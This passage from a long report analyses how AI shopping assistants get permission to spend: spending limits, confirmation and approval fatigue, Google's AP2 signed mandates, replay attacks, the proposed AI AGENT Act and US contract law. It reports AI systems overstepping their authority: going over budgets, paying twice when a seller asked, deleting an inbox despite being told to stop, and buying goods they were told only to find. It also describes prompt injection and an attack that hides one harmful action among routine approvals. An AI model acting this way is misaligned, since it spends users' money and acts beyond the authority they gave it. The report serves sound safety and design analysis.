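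Even the lower figures probably overstate performance. The researchers derived each policy from the person's answers to the same cases they then used to test the model, so the policy fitted those cases unusually well. The result measures whether a model follows a good policy, and users who had to write their own would get worse results.

Even in the favourable version, where nothing was wrong with the item or the seller, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 labels. They asked for confirmation in 33 and refused in 4. They were also more willing to let the assistant book hotels (50% of labels) than buy clothes (25%), so permission for one kind of purchase is little evidence of permission for another.

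These percentages are not reliable estimates of rates in real shopping. The fifteen people came from the researchers' own network and acted out someone else's profile with no money at stake. Two of them co-wrote the paper and supplied 30% of the labels, although the main results held without them. Agreement between people was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, since a person's answers to some cases helped predict their answers to others, but nobody repeated the same cases to test how stable the answers were. The models answered once from a single card, whereas a real assistant can keep looking for evidence.

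The 39% to 87% range also depends on the prompt, which stated that the user had delegated the purchase, wanted it completed and didn't want interruptions. A provider could write more careful instructions. Still, it's natural for a user to want an assistant to ask only when it has to, and the models differed widely under the same prompt.

### Limits during a negotiation

The 0.4% figure comes from an easy test of whether a model keeps to a spending limit. The card had a field that compared the price with the user's limit, and the model had to respond only once. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which one model bargained for a buyer and another for a seller over cars, electronics and property. The buyer's model knew the retail price and its budget, and had instructions to get the lowest price and reject any deal above the budget. The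 two models could exchange offers for up to thirty rounds.

Among the buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget most often, 11.8% of the time, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.3% and Qwen2.5-14B at 4.8%. The other six models ranged from 0.4% to 3.0%. The unweighted average of the nine is below 4%, and only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fits the often repeated claim that negotiating assistants break their budgets in about a tenth of cases. The average is still about nine times the rate in the labelled-card test.

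The budgets account for part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues tested each buyer with five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's wholesale cost. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. At the lowest budget, the seller could not accept without a loss and the buyer could not pay more without breaking its limit, so the only correct outcome was no deal, but some models made one anyway. A shopper's assistant faces the same situation whenever nothing suitable is available within the limit.

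The bargaining itself probably accounts for more of the gap. A model that negotiates has to keep comparing new offers with a budget it received at the start, while the other side pushes the price up. Age may also play a part, since no model appears in both studies and the three worst in the bargaining test were old or small. But better negotiators did not always stay within budget more often. o3, the best negotiator of the nine, exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Another language model decided when the two sides had reached a deal and at what price, so its misreadings could account for some of the smallest rates. Somebody would have to run the newer models through the bargaining test to learn how much of the gap comes from bargaining.

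A limit can also cost the user money when the assistant obeys it. Many buyers in the experiment revealed their budget when the seller asked, even though they had been instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers then built their offers around that figure, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. Buyers with higher budgets also stopped bargaining sooner, and their discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. If a wallet or a payment network enforces the limit, the bargaining model doesn't need to be given the full sum.

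PayBench would test spending limits under more realistic conditions, though Plunkett's proposal contains no results. In simpler tests, an assistant can score well by refusing every purchase. PayBench would pair each purchase the assistant should refuse with a nearly identical one that a single changed detail makes acceptable, so an assistant that refused everything would fail every acceptable case. It would also compare limits written into the model's instructions with limits built into the payment tool.

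Plunkett would keep a scenario only if at least seven of ten respondents agreed on the right action. This makes scoring fair but would exclude cases where users reasonably differ. In Shimizu and colleagues' favourable case, the most popular answer received only 52% of the labels. PayBench can therefore show whether an assistant obeys a clear rule, but it provides much less evidence of whether the assistant can identify the limit a particular user would set.

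*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested twelve model configurations on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. When a seller asked the assistant to pay again for data it had already bought, the assistant did so in 52 of 108 encounters. A per-purchase limit would not stop this if each payment is small, and a monthly limit would stop it only after the repeated charges had used up the month's allowance. Checking each new charge against what the user has already received would catch it.

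### Whether confirmation protects the user

If a limit can't capture all this, the assistant could ask for confirmation, which is the user's approval of a particular purchase before the assistant makes it. Confirmation has a clear advantage over any rule written in advance, because the user can judge the actual product, seller and terms. Its value depends on whether the assistant stops to ask and how carefully the user reads the request.

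An assistant may not ask even when it has been told to. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source assistant to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The newest models have the problem too. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A confirmation is more dependable if the payment cannot go through without it, as with the security check in ChatGPT Wallet.

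In Yan's main experiment, 113 American adults, none of whom worked in the software industry, took charge of an assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same eighteen scripted actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

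The first group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions, allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

People who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 54% in the group with a reviewing model and 60% in the group asked to approve everything. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the group asked to approve everything was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writers' gap with the reviewing-model group was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

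The rules did little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and for 31 of the 35 that concerned money. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed:

| Purchase beyond the task | Approved, when the user decided every action | Approved, when a model reviewed first | Approved, when the user had written "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel insurance, $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
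| Airport lounge pass, $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Yan's experiment did not examine why the rule-writers approved more. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a test, since they had set up the rules. The comparison is also uneven because the last column leaves out the few people who had chosen "allow" or "never" for spending. Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

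Some of these approvals may not count as overreach. Yan defines an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, but a participant who reads about a $12 insurance policy and decides it is worth having has authorised it, and the assistant was right to ask. Approvals that contradicted a participant's earlier wishes are more worrying. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. In the rule-writing group, "ask" rules later referred 56 actions beyond the task to people who had previously answered "never", and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much a permission system blocks.

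The experiment did not test a spending limit. The money rule covered every purchase, whatever the price, so "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass and "never" would have blocked the airport ride that the assigned tasks required. A user who can write "allow up to $10, and never buy extras" may need "ask" less. Yan recommends narrower rules of this kind and suggests that the software could propose them after several similar approvals. Participants spent no real money, so they may have given approval more readily than they would have with their own.

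### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests may start approving them without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how safety changes as an assistant asks more often. It uses 125 actions by assistants that write and run code, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled each action as safe, in need of approval or dangerous enough to block. A model scores the risk of each action, and actions that score above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer.

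The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a floor of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Asking more often leaves fewer dangerous actions unreviewed but tires the reviewer, so the safest rate is between asking rarely and asking constantly.

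When the reviewer could handle 25 requests, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. When the reviewer could handle 50 requests, the best policy sent 72% of actions for review. All these figures are high because Turan chose hard cases on which the scoring model performed badly.

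The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which Turan acknowledges in calling for a study with real people. The exact percentages don't apply to shopping, and even the general pattern is unproven for human users. In Yan's experiment, the people who faced the most requests, eighteen each, were the least likely to approve an action that went beyond their tasks. A session of about eleven minutes is too short to rule out fatigue, but something else must explain why the rule-writers approved so much.

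Approving three purchases a month would not tire anybody, but approving every substitution in a grocery order might. Purchase requests also compete for attention with requests about email, calendars and files. Turan's simulation shows how an attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among 50 routine ones. The simulated reviewer approved the harmful action 40% of the time when the assistant asked about 88% of the routine ones, but the attack failed when the assistant asked about only 26%. A dishonest shop could try something similar by breaking an order into many small approvals.

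Providers can test whether users still read the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the person catches them, and tracking whether the person disagrees with the assistant less often over time. A shopping assistant could occasionally show an order with the wrong size, and cancel the order if the user approves it. Such tests use up some of the attention they measure, and users might resent them, so a provider would have to run them sparingly and tell users about them.

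### Four ways to decide when to ask

A provider has at least four options. The assistant can ask about every purchase, follow a fixed rule such as a spending limit, submit each purchase to an independent check, or learn from the user's past answers.

Shimizu and colleagues added an independent check before each purchase. A second, cheaper model checked only whether the product information resolved the shopper's main concern. If it did not, the assistant had to ask the shopper for confirmation. Under the most permissive instruction, this check eliminated every purchase based on weak evidence and led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the assistant always asked. Having each model check its own evidence caught only 60% of those purchases.

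The checking model belonged to the same tier as GPT-5-mini, which was among the worst models for overreaching when it acted as the shopper. The checker may have done better because it had one narrow question to answer and no purchase to complete. The test also suited it, because the researchers had written the evidence to be either clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient. The checker agreed with their labels in 96% of cases. Real product pages are longer and less clear, and some sellers write them to mislead.

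The fourth option is to learn which purchases each user would let the assistant make without asking. A simple statistical model, fitted to 30 to 40 of a person's answers, predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases with a median accuracy of 79%. It did better than any of 80 combinations of model and instruction, but always predicting a person's most frequent answer was right 68% of the time. The best version had a precision of 65%, so the person had not cleared about a third of the purchases it would have made automatically. What the model learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels for the one person whose answers allowed a test.

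Assistants could better judge which purchases to make on their own if they had more data and asked users more often. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether people will let an assistant see their data. Its predictions are right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it has high confidence. A shopping assistant could likewise act on confident predictions and ask about the rest, although people may be less predictable about spending than about data.

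The four methods would treat the three purchases differently:

| Method | Detergent, $18 | Headphones, $49 | Internet plan, $1 at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Fixed limit of $50 | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Independent check of the evidence | Buys | Buys if the product information resolves the user's concern | Buys if the plan's description does |
| Line learned from the user's answers | Probably buys | Depends on earlier answers about final sales | Uncertain without earlier answers about services |

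The independent check could approve the headphones because it covers only whether they suit the user, not the seller or the returns policy. A fixed rule handles these better. The user could also require the assistant to ask before any final sale, any purchase from an unrated seller and any order that leads to later charges. These conditions are almost as easy to check as a price if the shop states them clearly.

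The best arrangement probably combines a spending limit enforced by software outside the model, a short list of conditions that always lead to a question, and an independent check on the quality of the evidence. The assistant can start asking more often as soon as what it learns about the user suggests it should, but it should ask less often only after the user has given many consistent answers about the same kind of purchase. None of these studies tested such a combination, and each part adds requests that could tire the user.

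The assistant could interrupt less for purchases that are easy to undo. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the action goes ahead. That would suit the detergent, which the user needs anyway, but a user who missed the countdown on the headphones would be left with something they can't return. The assistant should therefore wait for the user's approval before buying the headphones. The spending limit already covers the price, so the request should also show that the seller has no ratings and that the sale is final.

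## Signed records of the user's permission

The shop and the bank ordinarily can't see the user's mandate, so neither can check whether the user allowed a purchase. A signed mandate gives them a record they can check.

A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a document and the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign the document and that nobody has altered the document since.

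Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are developing it into a standard. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the core specification, and *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the individual fields. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over a model. They therefore treat every language model, including the user's own assistant, as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checks.

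### A purchase with the user present

AP2 uses two documents because the shop and the bank need to know different things. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the wallet that holds the card details, the shop's payment processor and, where necessary, the card network.

If the user is there to approve the $18 detergent, the purchase goes like this:

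1. The assistant puts the detergent in a basket, and the shop signs a record of the checkout with the items and the total.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates. The checkout mandate contains the shop's signed record, and the payment mandate names the shop, the amount and the card. Both include the same hash of the shop's record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the record.
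3. An approval screen shows the drafts to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The screen then signs both mandates. AP2 calls it a trusted surface and does not allow a language model to run it.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current basket, and its processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
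6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for online checkouts that AP2 is built to work with, the shop signs first, and the signature on the user's side also covers the shop's signature. A shop that later claimed a different price would contradict its own record.

Either the user's key or the provider's can sign in step 3. With the user's key, an issuer that the shop trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet holding that credential signs once the user approves. With the provider's key, the provider signs, and the shop relies on the provider's claim that the user approved. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but each shop has to decide which providers to trust.

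### A purchase without the user

Signed mandates are more useful when the user is away and has told the assistant to buy, for example, two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. If the user approves the finished order, an ordinary checkout can often serve the same purpose.

The assistant has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then signs open mandates, which contain conditions instead of a particular order. Each open mandate also contains the assistant's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the assistant's secret key.

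When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs a checkout record as before. The assistant fills in closed mandates for that order, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The seller checks the order against the conditions in the open checkout mandate, and the wallet checks the payment against those in the open payment mandate. Either one has to treat a condition it doesn't recognize as failed, and can then ask for the user's direct approval. The seller can also ask the user to step in if the request is too vague to fill, for instance because it doesn't name a specific product.

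### The household mandate, field by field

The user in the running example allowed purchases of household goods and services up to $50 each and $200 a month. If that permission starts in November, the two open mandates would look roughly like this:

| Mandate | Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | `vct` | `mandate.checkout.open.1` | Gives the type and version |
| Checkout | `checkout.line_items` | Left out | Allows any product |
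| Checkout | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Left out | Allows any shop |
| Payment | `vct` | `mandate.payment.open.1` | Gives the type and version |
| Payment | `payment.amount_range` | Maximum 5000, USD | Caps each payment at $50, counted in cents |
| Payment | `payment.budget` | Maximum 200.00, USD | Caps the total |
| Payment | `payment.agent_recurrence` | `ON_DEMAND` | Lets the assistant pay more than once |
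| Payment | `payment.allowed_payees` | Left out | Allows payment to any shop |
| Payment | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | The user's saved card | Rules out other cards |
| Payment | `payment.reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Ties the two mandates together |
| Both | `cnf` | The assistant's public key | Stops anyone else using the mandate |
| Both | `iat` and `exp` | 1 and 30 November | Give the dates of creation and expiry |

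The words "household goods and services" have disappeared. AP2 can list acceptable products by their ID numbers, but it has no condition for a category of goods. Developers can add new kinds of condition if they define an exact procedure for checking them in ordinary code, so a shop could not use a language model to decide whether headphones are a household good. A shop that hasn't adopted the new condition would have to treat it as failed.

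AP2 adds up every payment until the mandate expires, so the $200 works as a monthly limit only if the user signs a new mandate each month. Setting the recurrence to `MONTHLY` would instead make the assistant wait a month between purchases. The amount range is in cents, but AP2's example of a budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars, so a program that wrote this user's budget as 20000 could raise it to $20,000.

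All three purchases in the example satisfy these conditions. The detergent should pass. The headphones pass because AP2 defines no condition for the seller's ratings or the right to return goods. In AP2's sample checkout, the shop's record does include a returns policy, so the signed evidence could include the final-sale terms without anyone having checked them. The internet plan passes as a $1 payment because no condition covers renewals or contract length. The recurrence field limits the assistant's own repeat purchases, not what the internet company charges later.

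One pair of open mandates may not be enough to support all three purchases. The payment fields allow repeated use within a budget, but the core specification forbids an assistant to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one. Read literally, that rule would prevent the assistant from using the household mandate again after buying the detergent. AP2 is better suited to the concert tickets than to a standing budget.

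A signed mandate can also remain valid after the user changes their mind. If the user later says "do not buy" about a shirt, that instruction stays in the chat and does not cancel the open mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry, and its sample mandates last one hour. It also recommends that providers give users a way to manage active mandates. But the checks it prescribes for shops do not expressly include whether the user has withdrawn permission.

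### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the system behind Instant Checkout, relies mainly on a payment token restricted by merchant, amount and time. The payment company can enforce those limits, but the shop can't learn from the token alone what conditions the user gave the assistant.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell an approved assistant from an unknown bot. The assistant signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers assistants and issues card tokens tied to them, so that the network and the issuer can recognise payments the assistants make. A shop could use Visa's method to decide whether to admit an assistant and an AP2 mandate to decide whether to accept its order.

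AP2 protects the user only where companies use it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, AP2 is active only if both the shop and the assistant's platform support it. A shop that accepts a login and a saved card without asking for a mandate will still take the order.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the shop receives the mandates for the headphones and every signature is valid. The signatures prove the following:

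- *Origin.* The holder of a particular key signed the open mandates. The key belongs to the user's wallet or to the provider, depending on the arrangement.
- *Integrity.* Nobody has changed the mandates since.
- *Binding to a transaction.* This payment belongs to this order at this shop. The shop and the wallet can then check that the order meets the signed conditions.

AP2's documentation describes its mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" and offers them as an answer to assistants that misread or invent things. But the assistant drafts the mandates. If the user asks for unscented detergent and the assistant enters the product number of a scented one, the approval screen will show the wrong product. Every signature will still be valid if the user approves it without noticing.

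The approval screen is therefore the only protection against a bad translation from words into fields, and Yan's experiment showed how readily people can approve purchases that their task doesn't require. A signature doesn't prove that the user understood the conditions or wanted the headphones, and whether it amounts to consent is a separate question. The core specification's dispute rules treat the mandates more modestly, as evidence of what the user and the companies saw.

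*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. A blockchain can enforce permission someone has granted and leave a record for auditors, but it cannot prove that the person who gave it understood the decision or that the seller delivered.

Signed limits are still useful against an assistant that goes wrong. Gong and colleagues ran 36 simulated attacks on financial systems, such as raising an amount or switching the recipient. All 36 succeeded when the assistant could pay directly, and 20 succeeded when its own software checked the payments. None succeeded when a separate program checked each payment and signed a single-use approval. All three systems let the eight legitimate payments through. The test used no language model, and the researchers expected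 perfect scores wherever a check was mandatory. It therefore shows the checks work as designed, but not how often real assistants would need them.

### Using the same mandate twice

A signature remains valid however many times somebody presents it, so a signed approval can be reused, which security engineers call replay. If the shop's server is slow to respond to the detergent order, the assistant's software may send the order again, and the user may pay twice on one approval. An attacker who finds a copy of the mandate in a log could do the same on purpose.

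In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a fix at eBay. They built a checker that sits between the assistant and the shop and gives each mandate a single-use number. The checker records the number on first use and rejects any later request that carries it. It also computes a hash of the task, the assistant, the shop and the permitted action, and compares it with the one in the mandate, so a mandate meant for one shop fails at another.

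In a simulation with 5,000 requests, this checker stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate request. Another checker, which verified only the signature and the expiry date, stopped no attacks. At 10,000 transactions a second, the extra checks took about 3.8 milliseconds each. The checker needed the hash to stop a stolen mandate from working once at the wrong shop, and the number to stop it from being reused at the right one.

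The gap between 0% and 100% is weak evidence about real payments, because the weaker checker had no defence against either attack. The paper, from February 2026, also seems to describe an earlier version of AP2. In version 0.2, the closed payment mandate names the shop and includes the hash of the checkout, which blocks most attempts to use the mandate elsewhere.

Repeat orders at the same shop are still a weak point. AP2 forbids the assistant to sign overlapping orders, but the wallet, the network and the processor may choose whether to reject them. Prevention therefore depends mainly on the assistant, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. A provider can reduce the risk by having ordinary code control access to the assistant's key, but a single-use number checked by the wallet or processor would be safer because it works even if the assistant misbehaves.

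Under the household mandate, each closed mandate would need its own number, since the user wants the assistant to use the open one repeatedly. The budget needs separate protection. If the assistant has spent $150 of the $200 and sends two $40 orders at the same moment, the wallet could check each order against the same $150, approve both and let the total reach $230. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper on their company's own product, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose preventing this by reserving the money for one order before considering the next.

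### Evidence that survives a dispute

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, considers an assistant that buys a shirt its user told it only to find. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they don't connect the charge to the task.

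Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, sets five conditions for evidence that would settle such a dispute. He says that AP2 meets some of them. Set against its specification, they come out roughly as follows:

| Luitel's condition | What AP2 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the user's account, the assistant and the task | A signed open mandate containing the assistant's key | Whether the shop should trust that assistant |
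| Limits specific to the task | Conditions on products, shops, amounts and dates | Conditions of other kinds |
| A link across the whole transaction | One hash in both mandates, and receipts that refer to them | Steps before checkout, such as searching and logging in |
| A check before each action | Checks by the shop and the wallet before payment | Actions other than buying |
| Records that reveal later changes | Signatures on the mandates, the checkout record and the receipts | How long companies keep the records and how anyone retrieves them |

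Luitel also proposes that the provider keep the user's original words. The provider would turn them into rules, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show the rules to the user before the assistant starts. Investigators could then compare the rules with the user's words to find any mistranslation. AP2 defines no field for the original request.

He proposes linking the records with a reference number that accompanies every request in a task and appears in every company's files. The number would contain no personal details, and it would expire quickly because even a random number lets companies follow someone's activity. It would not authorise anything itself. At the end, the user would get a plain-language receipt saying, for example, that the assistant tried to check out and the shop blocked the purchase.

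AP2's receipts go to the assistant and the companies. Its specification lists the assistant and the merchant, but not the user, as possible sources of the checkout mandate in a dispute. A user in a dispute with their assistant's provider may therefore have to ask that provider or the merchant for the evidence. The specification suggests that companies could retrieve the checkout mandate automatically, using the transaction number in the payment mandate, but leaves the details for later.

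As Luitel points out, AP2 does not specify who bears the loss. With a complete set of records, a card network could use the mandates to establish that the headphones met every signed condition, but it would still need a rule to determine who pays.

### The AI AGENT Act

U.S. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a law that would require assistants to keep such records. He introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as bill S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

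The bill would let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them online. Luitel writes that the definition requires the user's authorisation to be transparent, documented, limited and revocable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that covered platforms would have to let users delegate their access and make it technically possible for registered assistants to operate there. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission and owe users duties that users could not waive.

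The duty to admit assistants would apply to large platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* puts the June discussion draft's threshold at 50 million US customers or subscribers, which would cover Amazon but not a small clothes shop. If the final law keeps these terms, Amazon could no longer simply shut out a registered assistant that its customer had chosen.

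In return, the draft bill would require assistants to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). A signed mandate would be one way to do so. The bill also generally requires assistants to keep real-time records of what they do for users. But Luitel notes that it does not expressly require verifiable evidence that runs across companies, from the user's request to the final outcome. A provider with a complete and accurate log could therefore still be unable to connect it to the shop's.

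### What NIST has put off

The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit. NIST had already begun work on the subject with a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify and authorise AI agents, audit their actions and prevent anyone from later denying those actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

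NIST proposes to start with agents that work inside an organisation, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Luitel reports that the first phase excludes agents arriving from untrusted outside sources, although NIST may take up public-facing and individual agents later. The first phase would therefore not cover a shopper's assistant visiting an unfamiliar shop, and the bill would depend on standards for a case that NIST has postponed. Tech Policy Press similarly objected that the prerequisites for the June draft were not yet in place.

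### European identity wallets

A 2024 regulation requires European Union member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these may provide a common way to prove such permissions. The wallets hold signed attestations of a person's attributes, such as a professional qualification. The regulation's definition of an attribute includes a right or permission, and its list of attributes for issuers to verify includes powers to represent another person. An attestation that a particular assistant may spend up to €50 for its user would arguably fit that definition, but shops and banks in different countries would need an agreed format to read it.

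AP2 could work with such a wallet. When a credential holder signs the mandates, the identity wallet could show the user the conditions and sign them. AP2's documentation also lists electronic attestations among the credentials a user can pay with.

European payment law makes it harder for an assistant to complete a purchase without the user, though. For many online payments, the payer has to approve a specific amount and payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. The user satisfies it by approving the finished detergent order. A user who signs a €50 limit for any shop has approved neither the final price nor the seller, so a purchase under that limit would need a fresh approval or an exemption, such as the one for small payments.

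## Whether the user is bound by a contract the assistant accepted

Suppose the mandates for the headphones are valid and the card issuer has paid the seller $49. The user may still have grounds for a refund, because approving a payment and making a contract are separate legal events. Contract law determines whether the assistant's order bound the user to the purchase and, if so, on what terms.

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and an intention to be bound. American and English law also require each side to give something, which is rarely in doubt in a sale. Courts judge intention by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, so a shopper who clicks "place order" has ordered the item even if they privately hoped the order would fail.

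In many online shops, an order is an offer to buy, which the assistant makes and the shop accepts. Depending on its terms, the shop accepts either when it confirms the order or only when it ships the goods. A buyer can normally withdraw an offer before it is accepted, so a user who spots an unwanted order in the assistant's log soon enough may be able to cancel it before there is a contract, even if the shop treats the sale as final.

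### Where the user's agreement could lie

When a person shops online, it is easy to find the moment of agreement. They see the product, have a chance to read the terms and click a button. When an assistant buys under a spending limit, no person sees the checkout page. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, argues that agreement then becomes harder to locate because it is spread over several events. For the headphones, the main candidates are these:

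| Event | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The original delegation | The user wanted household goods bought without being asked | The product, the seller and the terms |
| The settings | The user allowed purchases of up to $50 | Everything except the price |
| The assistant's click | Someone ordered these headphones on this seller's terms | Whether the click counts as the user's |
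| The payment | The issuer accepted a $49 charge to the user's card | Whether the user agreed to a final sale |

The user didn't mention headphones when delegating to the assistant, and the assistant made the click that bought them. A seller who wants to hold the user to the sale has to connect the purchase to the delegation, and that connection is weaker the more the user left to the assistant. If the user had named the model, the shop and the price, the click would only have carried out their decision.

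Patel, a lawyer, thinks many of these disputes will be about identity or authority. Once a court has decided who acted and what the user allowed, it will have fewer questions of contract law to settle. It must still determine which terms apply, since the shop, the payment service and the assistant's provider may each have their own. He advises companies to choose in advance which event counts as agreement, and to keep a copy of the terms as they stood at that moment.

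### The American rules on electronic agents

American states wrote their rules for automated contracts long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It is meant to remove objections to electronic contracts and leaves general contract law unchanged.

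The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Both a shop's checkout software and an assistant that buys under a spending limit fit this definition. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, despite the name. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

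Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. The user whose assistant bought the headphones therefore can't escape the contract merely because no person decided to buy them. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so it doesn't settle whether every term on the seller's website became part of the contract.

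Section 9 covers attribution, the rule for when a program's actions count as a person's. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the shop may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security check worked. Under the comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. One of its examples, a computer programmed by its owner to order goods when inventory data meet certain conditions, is close to the detergent case.

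The Act preserves the existing rules on attribution, and a court must look at the context to decide what effect an attributed record has, so a user who told the assistant not to buy a shirt has some room to argue that the order was never theirs. But the drafters also wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. If the assistant logged in as the user and placed an ordinary order, a court would probably side with the shop, which saw nothing unusual. The Act therefore does little to limit the tool view when an assistant disobeys its user.

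The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies nationwide, including in New York. Its provision in the U.S. Code, *General rule of validity* (2010), bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN gives no test for attribution, so the shop has to find one in state law.

E-SIGN also has a consumer disclosure rule designed for human readers. If another law requires a company to give a consumer information in writing, the company may send it electronically only after the consumer has consented in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open it. An assistant that ticks the consent box while signing up for an internet plan shows only that the assistant can open the information. The user may still be bound, because failing to meet this requirement does not by itself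 invalidate the contract.

### Whether section 10 covers the assistant's mistakes

Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of an assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. It interprets section 10(2) of UETA as letting the customer reverse such a purchase if the assistant provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the section similarly, and both papers conclude that providers should build in a review step.

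The review step is good advice, but section 10(2) of the statute protects only an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The standard case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website that offers no chance to correct it. To be protected, the shopper must promptly tell the shop on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The official comment limits this protection to human error and treats a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under other rules. The chance to correct the order also has to come from the shop's program, so a confirmation screen in the user's own assistant is not the safeguard the section describes.

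The best argument for the wider reading is that section 9 makes the assistant's acts the user's own, so its errors should count as errors made by the individual. But this conflicts with the comment's distinction between people and programs. It would also help few users, because most shops show the basket before the final click, so the assistant would have had an opportunity to notice the 100 mugs.

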